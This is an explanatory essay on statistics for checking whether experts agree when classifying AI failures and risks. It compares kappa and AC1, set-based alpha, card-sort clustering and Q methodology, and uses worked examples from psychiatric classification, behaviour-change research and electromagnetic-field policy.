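Suppose two sorters decide whether each of 100 cases is structural, first with a balanced deck and then with one in which few cases are structural.

| Deck | Both say "no" | Only sorter 1 says "yes" | Only sorter 2 says "yes" | Both say "yes" | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lopsided | 88 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.89 |

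The sorters agree on 90 cases in each deck, but kappa falls from 0.80 with the balanced deck to about 0.23 with the lopsided one. Chance agreement is 50% with the balanced deck. With the lopsided deck, each sorter says "no" to 93% of cases, so they would agree on 0.93² + 0.07², or 87%, by chance. Their actual agreement is only 3 points higher, out of a possible 13. Statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

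Kilem Gwet proposed the coefficient AC1 as a remedy. For two categories, its chance term is

*P*e = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of "yes" answers. Gwet assumes that sorters are certain about some cases and flip a fair coin on others, so that only the coin flips can produce chance agreement, and half of them do. Nobody can observe how often people flip coins, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the answers are spread, as 4π(1 − π). Half of that is the chance term. In the lopsided deck it is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93, or 0.13, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.89.

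*Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives the chance term in AC1 for *k* categories as Σ *p*c(1 − *p*c) / (*k* − 1). With this term, the three-card example has an AC1 of 0.56, which is close to its kappa and alpha because no category dominates the example.

### Is 0.23 or 0.89 the right answer?

Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the placements, as if people had made every one at random. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, adds that kappa's chance term can range from 0 to 1, although Gwet holds that it should never exceed 0.5. In that study, pairs of clinicians agreed on at least 88% of their judgments about schizoid personality disorder, but one pair's kappa was only 0.565, while its AC1 was 0.757. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a coefficient such as AC1 whenever one outcome accounts for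 more than 60% of cases.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent sorters who say "yes" equally often will *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. They also show that AC1 can be high even when agreement is as low as possible. In the lopsided deck, for example, suppose each sorter still says "yes" to seven cases, but never to the same one. They agree on the other 86 cases, AC1 is 0.84 and kappa is −0.08. Reporting only AC1 would suggest that the category is reliable, although the sorters did not agree on a single case that belongs in it.

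Kappa's defenders accept that it depends on the mix of cases. In reply to Gwet, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) quotes the statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who observed that high reliability is very hard to achieve when the cases are nearly all alike. Whether that is a fault in kappa depends on how the sorters' labels will be used.

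If two sorters each classify 95% of cards correctly, whatever the category, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 90.5% of cards in any deck. When half the cards are structural, kappa and AC1 are both 0.81. When only 5% are structural, kappa falls to 0.45 and AC1 rises to 0.89. The sorters' accuracy has not changed, so neither coefficient measures skill alone. But when one sorter labels a card "structural", the chance that the other does too has dropped from 90.5% to 50%, because about half of the cards with that label are now mistakes. Kappa reflects this drop, which matters to someone who wants to pull the structural cases out of an incident database, but AC1 does not.

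For that purpose, 0.23 is the better figure, although it is based on only 12 cases that at least one sorter called structural. The 0.89 mainly reflects how many cases both sorters judged not to be structural.

Kappa can mislead too. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, Çetin and Danış (2026) had three emergency physicians judge whether 117 patients had a valid reason for a urinary catheter. The physicians found no valid reason in 0.9%, 8.5% and 25.6% of patients. Fleiss' kappa for this verdict was 0.199 and AC1 was 0.792, so kappa was the better indicator of their disagreement. Kappa was less helpful for the separate reasons. It was −0.026 for neurogenic bladder, which one physician ticked for 44 patients and another for none, and almost the same (−0.009) for end-of-life care, which hardly any patients qualified for. AC1 correctly ranked neurogenic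 bladder as one of the two items with the least agreement. Çetin and Danış recommend reporting both coefficients for each item, since a large gap between them indicates that one answer is rare.

If every answer is identical, kappa is undefined because its denominator is zero, but AC1 can still be calculated, as *ragR* (2026) notes. Organisers who choose their own cards can avoid most of these problems by balancing the deck. Those who draw cases at random from an incident database can't balance the deck, so they should publish the full table of counts and avoid comparing their kappa with one from a balanced deck.

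### Agreement on a single category

An overall coefficient can hide a category that sorters often disagree about. The simplest check is specific agreement, the probability that a second sorter chooses a category given that one sorter has. In the lopsided deck, this is 2 × 2 / (2 × 2 + 10), or 29%, for "structural" and 95% for "not structural".

It is also possible to calculate a kappa for each category by treating every placement as a yes-or-no answer, such as "accident" or "not accident". For the three cards and ten sorters, the results are:

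| Category | Specific agreement | Kappa for the category |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81% | 0.63 |
| Accident | 35% | 0.15 |
| Structural | 78% | 0.70 |

The overall kappa of 0.51 does not show how much weaker "accident" is than the other two categories. Sorters confuse it with misuse on the dictator card and with structural risk on the Uber card, the two disputed cards, so the author should start with the definition of "accident". Moons and Vandervieren prove that Fleiss' kappa always equals the sum of the category kappas' numerators divided by the sum of their denominators.

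### Cases that belong to several categories

So far, each sorter has had to choose one category per card. That rule is a poor fit for a scheme such as Google DeepMind's, whose areas of risk overlap by design. If sorters may choose several categories, a coefficient that requires an exact match counts it as a complete disagreement when one sorter chooses "accident and structural" and another chooses only "structural".

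The Jaccard index gives partial credit. It divides the number of categories that both sorters chose by the number that at least one of them chose:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The overlap index is 1/2 for "accident and structural" against "structural", and 0 for "accident and structural" against "misuse". Juan Mezzich and colleagues built a kappa from this index for child psychiatrists who could give each patient up to three diagnoses. They averaged the overlap between psychiatrists who had seen the same patient, then estimated chance agreement from the overlap between all pairs of diagnoses in the study.

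Krippendorff's alpha can do the same job with 1 − *J* as its distance. In this invented example, two sorters tag four cards:

| Card | Sorter 1 | Sorter 2 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | misuse | misuse | 0 |
| 2 | accident | accident, structural | 0.5 |
| 3 | structural | accident, structural | 0.5 |
| 4 | structural | structural | 0 |

The observed disagreement is 0.25. The eight answers form 28 pairs, whose average distance is 19/28, or 0.68. This set-based alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25 / 0.68, or 0.63. If only identical sets counted as agreement, alpha would be 0.39. The difference comes from partial overlap between sets, so the lower figure is better for someone who regards partial overlap as a serious failure.

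The Jaccard index is undefined if two people both choose no categories, so "fits none" has to be a separate answer. Moons and Vandervieren avoid this problem by treating each category as a yes-or-no question and pooling the results. Their method treats two people who both leave a category unticked as agreeing as much as two who both tick it, which may not suit every study.

In their method, a category that everybody ticks for every case also adds nothing to the coefficient, because the expected agreement is already 100%. This matters for structural risk if sorters regard structure as a perspective on all cases and tick "structural" every time. They would agree completely on that category, but the coefficient would reflect only how they used the others. Moons and Vandervieren suggest a correction that sets chance agreement to zero for such a category. It seems simpler to report that everyone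 ticked it, since a label that applies to every case doesn't help to classify them.

### Confidence intervals

A coefficient from a small deck is very uncertain, as resampling the cards shows, in the same way as the earlier bootstrap of sorters. In the three-card example, three cards can be drawn with repeats in 27 equally likely ways. Kappa ranges from −0.11, when the dictator card comes up three times, to 0.75, when the power-grid card comes up twice and the Uber crash card once. If the power-grid card comes up three times, kappa is undefined because everyone has given the same answer.

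Larger studies have the same problem to a lesser degree. For the five obstetricians and 20 traces, the 95% interval around 0.45 runs from 0.22 to 0.67. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that a study needs 144 cases with three observers, or 95 with eight, to estimate an agreement rate of about 80% to within five points either way when 35% of cases are abnormal. The margin usually shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so eight sorters and a deck of 25 cards would give a margin of roughly ten points.

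Those figures allow for the choice of cases. If the organisers also want to generalise to other experts, they should resample the sorters too. They also need to check how their software calculates the standard error, because several common packages assume that the true kappa is zero. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that this assumption tends to make the interval too narrow.

### Thresholds are conventions

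Researchers often translate coefficients into words. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a statistics page from the University of York, sets out two popular scales:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch (1977) | Altman (1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | poor | (none) |
| 0 to 0.20 | slight | poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial | good |
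| 0.81 to 1 | almost perfect | very good |

*Beyond Training* correctly calls 0.74 "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, but Nahm and colleagues call 0.73 "moderate", which doesn't match that scale.

The York page prefers Altman's wording, partly because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, but Landis and Koch's paper has over 92,000 citations. Moons and Vandervieren say the scale has no supporting evidence and is based on Landis and Koch's personal experience with Cohen's kappa for two raters and two categories. People now apply the scale to almost any coefficient, including AC1. For the lopsided deck, using AC1 would change the label from "fair" to "almost perfect".

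Krippendorff usually recommends stricter cutoffs, with researchers relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.800, drawing tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discarding anything lower. These cutoffs are conventions too, and their strictness depends on the deck. With two sorters and 100 cases, an alpha of 0.8 allows ten disagreements in the balanced deck but only two in the lopsided one, if the overall share of "yes" answers stays the same.

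A label also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. In one example, Moons and Vandervieren apply their version of kappa to three teachers' marking of six students' answers and get 0.692, which counts as "substantial" agreement. But only 89% of 10,000 bootstrap samples reached that range. The highest label the teachers could claim with 95% confidence was "fair".

A better threshold would depend on what people will do with the categories. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest that an agreement level of 0.70 might be acceptable for measuring the heart rates of recreational runners but would probably be too low in medicine. Similarly, a researcher counting broad trends in AI incidents could tolerate many individual disagreements, provided they don't all lean the same way. But if a law imposed extra duties on companies whose incidents count as misuse, each disagreement could change what a company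 has to do. Before the sort, the organisers should name the use and set a threshold for each category that matters to it.

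## Do experts who are given no categories form the same groups?

Kappa and alpha compare choices from a common list of categories, which an open sort doesn't have. One sorter may label a pile "negligence" while another labels the same cards "commercial pressure" and uses "negligence" for different cards. Analysts therefore start by ignoring the labels and comparing only which cards each person put together.

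### From piles to a tree

Suppose ten sorters each group five cards, with invented results. The cards describe the boat-racing agent, the CoinRun agent, the Uber crash, the 2010 flash crash and a hacker's attack on a power grid. All ten sorters put the boat and CoinRun together. Four of them pair the Uber crash with the flash crash and leave the hacker alone. The other six add the Uber crash to the boat and CoinRun. Of those six, three pair the flash crash with the hacker and three leave both alone. The co-occurrence matrix counts how many sorters put each pair of cards together:

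| | CoinRun | Uber crash | Flash crash | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CoinRun | | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Uber crash | | | 4 | 0 |
| Flash crash | | | | 3 |

Hierarchical clustering turns the matrix into a tree. It starts with every card on its own and keeps joining the two most similar groups until only one is left. Here it joins the boat and CoinRun first, then adds the Uber crash. The next step depends on how the analyst measures the similarity of two groups. Single linkage uses the most similar pair of cards, one from each group. Four sorters put the flash crash with the Uber crash, so it joins the group of three. Average linkage uses the mean over all such pairs. The flash crash scores 4/3 with the group of three and 3 with the power grid, so it joins the power grid.

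An analyst who wanted two groups would therefore get a different answer from each method. Single linkage puts four cards in one group and leaves the hacker alone, which none of the ten sorters did. Neither tree contains the most popular arrangement, which four people made, because the Uber crash can't form a pair with the flash crash once it has joined the boat and CoinRun.

*Card Sorting*, the essay on website design, calls such a tree "essentially" an average of everyone's groups. It still recommends clustering over judging the data by eye, because judging by eye works for five people and a few cards but not for 30 people and 100 cards. It also suggests that 25 to 30 sorters who know the subject will give much the same result as several hundred, though it bases this on a single published study.

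Clustering produces a tree from any data, so a tree is no evidence that people think in nested categories. *Do Clinicians Conceptualize DSM-IV Disorders Hierarchically?* (Keeley, Flanagan and Blashfield, 2012) tested separately for nested thinking by having 76 clinicians sort 67 psychiatric diagnoses. The instructions were either to make progressively larger and smaller groups or just to place similar groups next to each other. The sorts were hierarchical under both instructions, regardless of the clinicians' profession or expertise. The same may not be true of AI failures, because failures with the same cause may lead to different harms, and failures with different causes may lead to the same harm.

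Multidimensional scaling draws a map instead of a tree. It places the cards so that the distance between any two matches, as nearly as possible, the share of sorters who separated them. Four of the five cards fit exactly on a line, with the boat and CoinRun at 0, the Uber crash at 0.4 and the flash crash at 1. The map thus shows that the Uber crash lies between the other two kinds of case, which the tree does not show. But the power-grid card should be 1 away from both the boat and the Uber crash, and 0.7 from the flash crash. Any point 1 away from both the boat and the Uber crash is about 1.26 from the flash crash, so no map can be exact, however many dimensions it has. The analyst has to accept some distortion, choose the number of dimensions and then decide what each one means.

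### How alike are two sorts?

The adjusted Rand index compares two sorts without using the group labels. Suppose one person groups six cards as {1,2,3},{4,5,6} and another as {1,2},{3,4},{5,6}. Six cards form 15 pairs. The first person put 6 pairs together and the second put 3 together, including 2 that the first also put together (1 with 2, and 5 with 6). Both separated another 8 pairs, so they agree on 10 of the 15, and the unadjusted Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67.

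Much of that agreement would arise by chance. If *M* is the number of pairs that both people put together, *P*1 and *P*2 are the numbers that each put together, and *N* is the number of all pairs, then

ARI = (*M* − *E*) / (½(*P*1 + *P*2) − *E*), where *E* = *P*1*P*2 / *N*

In the example, *E* is 6 × 3 / 15, or 1.2, and the index is (2 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2), or about 0.24. Like kappa, it is 1 for identical sorts and averages 0 for random ones.

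An index of 0.24 is the highest score possible with these group sizes, but it isn't evidence of real agreement here, because chance would produce it 60% of the time. If the cards were dealt at random into three pairs, 9 of the 15 possible deals would score 0.24 against the first person's groups, and the other 6 would score −0.36. With a small deck, the organisers should shuffle and deal the cards many times and report how often random groups score at least as high as the sorters' groups.

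Edit distance is easier to explain to people who dislike formulas. It is the smallest number of cards someone would have to move to turn one sort into the other. In the example it is 2, since moving cards 3 and 4 into a new group is enough.

Neither the edit distance nor the index distinguishes a finer sort from a contradictory one. If a third person makes {1,2},{3},{4,5},{6}, the edit distance from the first sort is again 2, and the index is 0.38. This person only subdivided the first person's groups, but the second person joined cards 3 and 4, which the first had separated. To tell the two cases apart, one can count the pairs that the finer sorter joined and the coarser sorter split. The count is 1 of 3 joined pairs for the second person and 0 of 2 for the third.

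When sorters build whole hierarchies, the hierarchies need to be compared at every level. Sabbaghan and colleagues simulated hierarchies that differed increasingly from a "true" one and found that three statistics, including Cohen's kappa, were informative when used together.

### Clinicians and the ICD-11

The World Health Organization (WHO) used both scaling and sorting when it revised the mental-health chapter of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD). It wanted a structure in which clinicians could quickly find the category they needed.

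For *A global clinicians' map of mental disorders to improve ICD-11* (2012), 1,371 psychiatrists and psychologists in 64 countries rated the similarity of pairs of disorders. Such ratings give the same kind of matrix as a card sort does. Scaling produced three dimensions: internalising or externalising (roughly, distress turned inwards or acted out), developmental or adult onset, and functional or organic (with an identified physical cause). The structure proposed for ICD-11 at the time fitted the clinicians' judgments moderately better than that of ICD-10 or the American manual, DSM-IV.

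The second study was a true open sort. In *Mental Health Professionals' Natural Taxonomies of Mental Disorders*, Reed, Roberts and colleagues (2013) asked 517 professionals in eight countries to group 60 cards, each naming a disorder, by similarity. The professionals then merged and split their groups to form a hierarchy. The researchers converted the sorts into distance matrices for cluster and correlation analysis. The results were extremely stable across countries, professions and the diagnostic manuals the professionals used. The consensus structure differed from both ICD-10 and DSM-IV but matched the ICD-11 proposals in many respects.

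The published ICD-11 differs a lot from ICD-10. ICD-10's decimal codes allowed at most ten groupings, so anxiety disorders shared one with stress-related and somatoform disorders. ICD-11 has 21 groupings, with separate ones for anxiety and stress. It also drops the grouping for disorders that begin in childhood, so separation anxiety disorder, for example, is now grouped with the other anxiety disorders. In *Innovations and changes in the ICD‐11 classification*, Reed, First and colleagues (2019) write that the two studies informed decisions about the structure. But they also credit a more flexible coding system and an effort to align ICD-11 with DSM-5, so it's impossible to tell how many of the changes the clinicians caused.

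The ICD-11 revisers went against the clinicians' judgments on at least one point. ICD-10 had put organic and non-organic sleep disorders in different chapters. Reed, First and colleagues call that separation obsolete, and ICD-11 has a single chapter for sleep disorders, even though functional versus organic was one of the three dimensions along which clinicians judged similarity. The revisers were probably right, because a habit of thought shared by a thousand clinicians is poor evidence about what causes insomnia, even if it is a good guide to where they will look for a diagnosis.

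Agreement between experts' groups and an existing taxonomy can also be circular. *Increasing Clinical Utility by Aligning the DSM and ICD With Clinicians' Conceptualizations* makes clear that clinicians learn to think about disorders from the manuals. If the 517 professionals had reproduced ICD-10, they might only have been repeating what they had learned. Their departures from both manuals are harder to explain that way, so they are the more interesting part of the result. Alignment researchers who have read about accident, misuse and structural risk for years are in a similar position. If they produced those three categories in an open sort, the result would support the categories much less than it appeared to.

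Both studies concern how diagnoses are arranged. The field trials for the DSM-5, the American manual, examined the separate question of whether two clinicians give the same patient the same diagnosis.

### Eighteen experts and 85 techniques

Behaviour change techniques, such as setting a goal or recording one's own behaviour, are the active ingredients of programmes that help people do things like stop smoking or exercise more. In *The Behavior Change Technique Taxonomy (v1) of 93 Hierarchically Clustered Techniques*, Michie, Richardson and colleagues (2013) drew up a list of techniques from six earlier classifications and revised it with the help of 14 experts. Another 18 experts, 16 of them from the United Kingdom, then did an open sort online. They saw the techniques in random order, with definitions, and could make up to 24 groups, with instructions to group "by the mechanism of change,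 NOT the mode of delivery".

The experts made between 5 and 24 groups each, with an average of 15. Michie and colleagues combined the 18 matrices, ran a hierarchical cluster analysis and compared solutions with 2 to 20 groups. They chose 16, partly because Dunn's index was highest there. This index is the smallest distance between two techniques in different groups divided by the largest distance between two in the same group. Its value was 0.57, so even in the best solution some techniques in different groups were more alike than some in the same group. When the data were resampled 10,000 times, seven of the 16 groups had strong support, of about 95% or more. The weakest group, "covert learning", had 73%.

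Participants who make larger groups have more influence over which techniques look alike, so the method does not quite give everyone's grouping equal weight, which is why Michie and colleagues preferred it to a committee. With 85 techniques in groups of roughly equal size, someone who made 5 groups would have put 680 pairs together, and someone who made 24 would have put about 111 together.

The existing classifications were either plain lists or groupings that their developers had chosen, often based on a theory. Two of these, by overlapping teams, had used a handful of broad headings such as "motivation". Michie and colleagues thought 16 groups were too many to remember and would have liked a simpler level of broad headings above them, but found none in the data. The main change was therefore the addition of 16 headings to a long list. The researchers based the headings on the words that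 sorters had used, though the most common word, "behavior", probably did little to distinguish the groups. They then renamed three headings for readers from other disciplines, for example changing "reinforcement" to "scheduled consequences". The finished taxonomy has 93 techniques and the tree has 85, so at least eight were never separate cards in the sort.

*From lists of behaviour change techniques (BCTs) to structured hierarchies* (Cane, Richardson and colleagues, 2014) compared the 16 groups from the open sort with a closed sort, in which 18 experts assigned the techniques to 14 domains taken from theory. The experts reliably placed 59 techniques, 12 of them only just. Of 208 pairings of a group with a domain, 34 overlapped more than chance would predict, and only six overlapped well. Experts could therefore use the theorists' categories for most techniques, although the open sort had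 produced largely different groups. Without the open sort, the theorists' categories would have looked like the ones experts form themselves.

An open sort of techniques also can't establish that people will recognise a technique when they meet it. Michie and colleagues tested this separately by having pairs of researchers code descriptions of real programmes. Of the 26 techniques that came up often enough to assess, 23 had a kappa of at least 0.60. But this kappa was adjusted for rare categories, and for a yes-or-no label it equals twice the proportion of descriptions on which the coders agreed, minus one. In the second round, which had 40 descriptions, a score of 0.60 means that the coders disagreed about eight, and they could conceivably never have agreed that the technique was present. Another 62 techniques were too rare to assess.

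Marques, Wright and colleagues have since turned the taxonomy into an ontology, which also defines how its categories relate to one another (*The Behaviour Change Technique Ontology*, 2024).

### What an open sort of AI failures might turn up

For example, a taxonomy might classify AI failures by the harm they do, and a deck of 12 invented cases might pair each of four harms with each of three causes.

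| Cause | Injury | Financial loss | Loss of privacy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen objective | Delivery robot trained for speed hits a cyclist | Trading agent paid by volume ruins its client | Assistant trained to please reveals a patient's file | Hiring model trained on past choices rejects women |
| Rushed release | Car goes on sale with brakes untested in rain | Loan software misplaces decimal points | Chatbot displays other users' messages | Face scanner untested on dark skin locks people out |
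| Deliberate abuse | Hacker crashes a drone into a crowd | Fraudster clones a manager's voice | Spy tricks an email assistant into leaking letters | Landlord tunes a model to reject one ethnic group |

In a closed sort, nearly everyone would put the cyclist under "injury" and the cloned voice under "financial loss". The hit ratio would be close to 100%, and the author could reasonably report that the categories are clear. In an open sort, the same people might make three piles, one for each row. Of the 66 pairs of cards, 12 share a category in the taxonomy and 18 share a pile in the open sort. No pair shares both, so the adjusted Rand index is −0.28. Negative values like this are a sign that each grouping splits up the other's groups.

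That result would be a reason to record the cause of each case in a second field, and to doubt that researchers will look for the cases of the hiring model and the locked-out workers in the same place. It wouldn't make the taxonomy wrong, because an insurer or a court may need to know who was hurt and how, even if engineers find another grouping more natural.

The instructions could easily spoil the test. Michie and colleagues had good reason to ask for groups by mechanism, but doing so here would amount to telling sorters to use the rows. Psychologists traditionally told people that there was no right set of categories and asked them to group whatever seemed similar. *Card Sorting* advises website designers to state the purpose instead, so that people group items as they would expect to find them. For AI failures, it makes sense to give the neutral instruction first and then ask for a second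 sort for a stated use, such as searching an incident database.

People can form the same piles but disagree about what the cases have in common, so their labels matter too. Two people might both group the four rushed releases together, which gives an index of 1, but one might label the pile "negligence" and the other "competitive pressure". Krueger and his critics disagreed about blame in much the same way over the word "accident". Sorters might also form no structural pile, even though many of them mention incentives when explaining their other piles. That would support the view that structure is a perspective on every case.

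### Shared words and hidden camps

Sorters may be grouping items by the words in their names rather than by what the items mean. In the behaviour change study, only one of the 16 groups had 100% support, and it contained "social support (practical)", "social support (general)" and "social support (emotional)". These probably do belong together, but people could also have matched them without reading the definitions. Shared words can't be the whole explanation, since the group with four kinds of "reward" in it had only 90% support. The risk was greater for the clinicians, whose cards showed only names, because a name like "separation anxiety disorder" strongly suggests where it belongs. Cards that describe cases are safer if their writers have removed such cues.

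Averaging is a worse problem in a field with factions. Suppose 20 people sort the 12 cards, and 12 of them group by harm and 8 by cause. In the co-occurrence matrix, two cards with the same harm score 60%, two with the same cause score 40%, and all other pairs score zero. Average linkage then produces four groups that match the taxonomy and show no sign that 8 people sorted differently. If three of the majority had sorted by cause instead, the tree would have had three groups, one for each cause, and the author would have concluded the opposite.

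Resampling the sorters would reveal this only when the camps are nearly equal in size. Comparing every sorter with every other works better. In this example, 94 of the 190 pairs of people would have an index of 1 and the other 96 would have −0.28, so the split would be obvious. Members of real camps rarely agree so completely, and finding the camps usually takes a factor analysis of the people instead of the cards.

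## What can Q methodology show about disagreement between experts?

Q methodology is a way to find groups of people who think alike about a contested subject. Participants rank statements on a fixed grid by how much they agree with them, and a factor analysis then groups the participants, rather than the statements, into shared viewpoints. The psychologist William Stephenson introduced it in 1935. Nahm and colleagues' "Q-sorts" have little in common with Stephenson's method beyond the use of cards and the "Q" in the name, because they were closed card sorts in which participants didn't rank anything.

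### From a heap of opinions to a few viewpoints

Churruca, Ludlow and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of Q-methodology in healthcare research*, divide a Q study into seven stages. The first is choosing a topic on which people can be expected to share some views and differ on others. Researchers then collect the *concourse*, which is everything people can sensibly say about the topic. Hurd and Brown, in *The Future of the Q Methodology Movement*, studied a dispute among Q methodologists this way. They took 40 statements from the field's email discussion list, had 42 people rank them, and found four viewpoints, two of them loyal to Stephenson in different ways. For AI taxonomies, the threads under Krueger's and Shah's posts would be a good place to start. Interviews would help too, because many opinions in AI safety exist only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations, as *Big Picture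 AI Safety* (2024) points out.

Researchers cut the concourse to a few dozen statements, pilot them, and then choose participants to get a variety of views. Churruca and colleagues give 40 to 60 participants as typical, and the STEPS Centre's *Methods Vignettes* give 12 to 40. A study of AI risk could recruit from each of the four research areas in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026): technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative.

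Each participant usually sorts the statements into three rough piles (agree, disagree and neutral), then spreads them over a grid with few places at the ends and many in the middle. The researchers often ask about the extreme placements afterwards. They correlate every person's ranking with everyone else's and extract factors, each representing a pattern that several rankings share. Next they rotate the factors, redrawing the axes so that each person is close to one of them. To interpret a factor, they take a weighted average of the rankings that belong to it. *Software Engineering Research Community Viewpoints on Rapid Reviews* (2019) describes the result as the ranking of a hypothetical participant who best represents the people with that view.

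### Three experts rank nine statements

Statements for testing a taxonomy should be about what ought to define a category. "The Uber crash was an accident" is unsuitable because it classifies a single case, which is a task for a card sort, and "AI will probably cause a catastrophe" is unsuitable because it is a forecast. The nine statements below are invented, though several resemble positions from the disputes over accident, misuse and structural risk. Three invented experts score them from −2 to +2 on a grid with one place at −2, two at −1, three at 0, two at +1 and one at +2.

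| Statement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Whether somebody wanted the harm should decide the category | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2. Cases that need the same remedy belong together | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| 3. A category should show who suffers the harm | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| 4. Incentives matter more than the last mistake before the harm | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 5. Every case should have exactly one category | 0 | +1 | −1 |
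| 6. What the AI system was pursuing matters more than what its users wanted | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| 7. Harms that have happened need separate categories from harms that might | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 8. A court should be able to apply the categories without technical help | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 9. Categories should point to whoever could have prevented the harm | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The grid makes the correlation easy to calculate. Everyone's scores average zero, and their squares always add up to 4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 12. If *d* is the difference between two people's scores for a statement, the correlation between those people is

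*r* = 1 − Σ*d*² / 24

A and B differ by one point on four statements, so Σ*d*² is 4 and *r* is 0.83. Between A and C, Σ*d*² is 34 and *r* is −0.42. Between B and C, Σ*d*² is 38 and *r* is −0.58.

Nine statements are too few for a real study. If people filled in the grid at random, the correlation between two of them would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.35, so −0.42 could easily be due to chance. With 40 statements the standard deviation is 0.16.

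A principal component analysis, one common way of extracting factors, gives each person a *loading* on each factor, which is the correlation between that person's ranking and the factor. Here are the loadings on the first two factors, before and after varimax, the most common automatic rotation:

| Expert | Factor 1, unrotated | Factor 2, unrotated | Factor 1, varimax | Factor 2, varimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
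| A | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.96 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.87 | −0.41 |
| C | −0.74 | 0.66 | −0.24 | 0.97 |

The unrotated version looks like one dispute with two sides, with A and B at one end and C at the other. The rotated version looks like two separate viewpoints, one with remedies and the system's own goals at the top and the other with the victims there. Both versions account for the same 95% of the variance, so fit is no reason to prefer either. The rankings slightly support the rotated version, because someone who simply held the opposite view to A and B would have put statement 7 at the top, and C put it in the middle.

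### Camps or scatter?

When a card sort has a low agreement coefficient, a Q study of the same people can help show whether they belong to a few camps or each have their own idea of the categories, which the coefficient alone doesn't show. Suppose half of the sorters put the Uber crash under structural risk, and nearly all of those share C's viewpoint. Rewording the definitions probably won't make the two halves agree, because they want to use the categories for different purposes. The taxonomy's author could choose one purpose and say so, or record two things about each case. But if both halves include people with every viewpoint, or if the study finds hardly any shared viewpoints, vague definitions are a more likely explanation for the disagreement.

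A Q study can't show whether the Uber crash belongs under structural risk, because the participants never classify it. A and C could follow a clear definition and both put a hacker's attack under misuse, even though C thinks intention is a poor basis for categories. A and B could agree on every principle and still classify the crash differently. The card sort should come before the Q study, because ranking statements about intention and incentives would prompt the sorters to look for those things on the cards.

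Q methodology also serves a different purpose from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and can revise their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. They report panel averages, which can hide two camps. They also acknowledge that two of their categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Their data are public, so somebody could correlate the experts with each other to look for camps, but those camps would differ over which risks are serious, not over how to categorize them. Not every Delphi study seeks consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used its first round to find what 29 European experts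 on AI disagreed about most, but it grouped their answers by theme, which doesn't necessarily show which experts share a whole set of views.

### Thirty-two experts on electromagnetic fields

Research on electromagnetic fields, another contested risk, offers a good precedent. Most reviews find weak evidence that everyday exposure, such as from power lines and mobile phones, damages health, but the long-term effects are uncertain and experts give governments different advice. *Different roles of electromagnetic field experts when giving policy advice* (Spruijt, Knol and colleagues, 2015) examines why their advice differs when they have much the same research to go on.

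They asked the 50 most-published authors on the subject to nominate colleagues, and 32 of the 97 nominees took part. Each ranked 38 statements about science and policy from −4 to +4. A principal component analysis with varimax rotation produced four viewpoints, which the researchers call roles:

| Role | Experts | Share of variance | Typical position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warners | 13 | 18% | Current policy is inadequate, and more research and precaution are needed |
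| Pro-science experts | 10 | 17% | Policy should rest entirely on the best scientific knowledge |
| Status quo experts | 6 | 11% | Current policy is adequate, and experts should answer the questions policymakers ask |
| Issue advocates | 3 | 10% | Experts should work closely with policymakers and recommend the best option |

The experts also recommended policies in their own words. Early warners mostly wanted precaution and stricter standards, while the pro-science and status quo experts recommended evidence-based policy and the existing international guidelines. These answers support the viewpoints, because one that predicts what people say outside the Q-sort is less likely to be an artefact of the grid. Participants also tended to think their colleagues saw the risks much as they did, so Spruijt and colleagues found groups that their own members hadn't noticed.

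The boundaries between the four roles are not very secure. The pro-science and status quo rankings correlate at 0.58, and the two groups gave similar advice. They differed mainly over how humble scientists should be and how much citizens' knowledge is worth. Only three experts were issue advocates, the minimum that the researchers allowed for a factor, and only one of them offered any policy advice. When Spruijt and colleagues tried the other standard analysis, centroid extraction with manual rotation, three of the roles came out much the same, but the fourth seemed to split in two. That analysis used only 25 of the experts. They kept the first version because it included all 32, but including more experts doesn't show that the fourth role is real.

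Together, the four factors explain 56% of the variance, but this figure also needs to be compared with chance. Factor analysis finds factors in any data, much as clustering finds a tree. If 32 people had placed the 38 statements at random, the four largest factors would still have explained roughly 35%. The factors from the experts' sorts clearly explain more than that, but only by about 20 percentage points.

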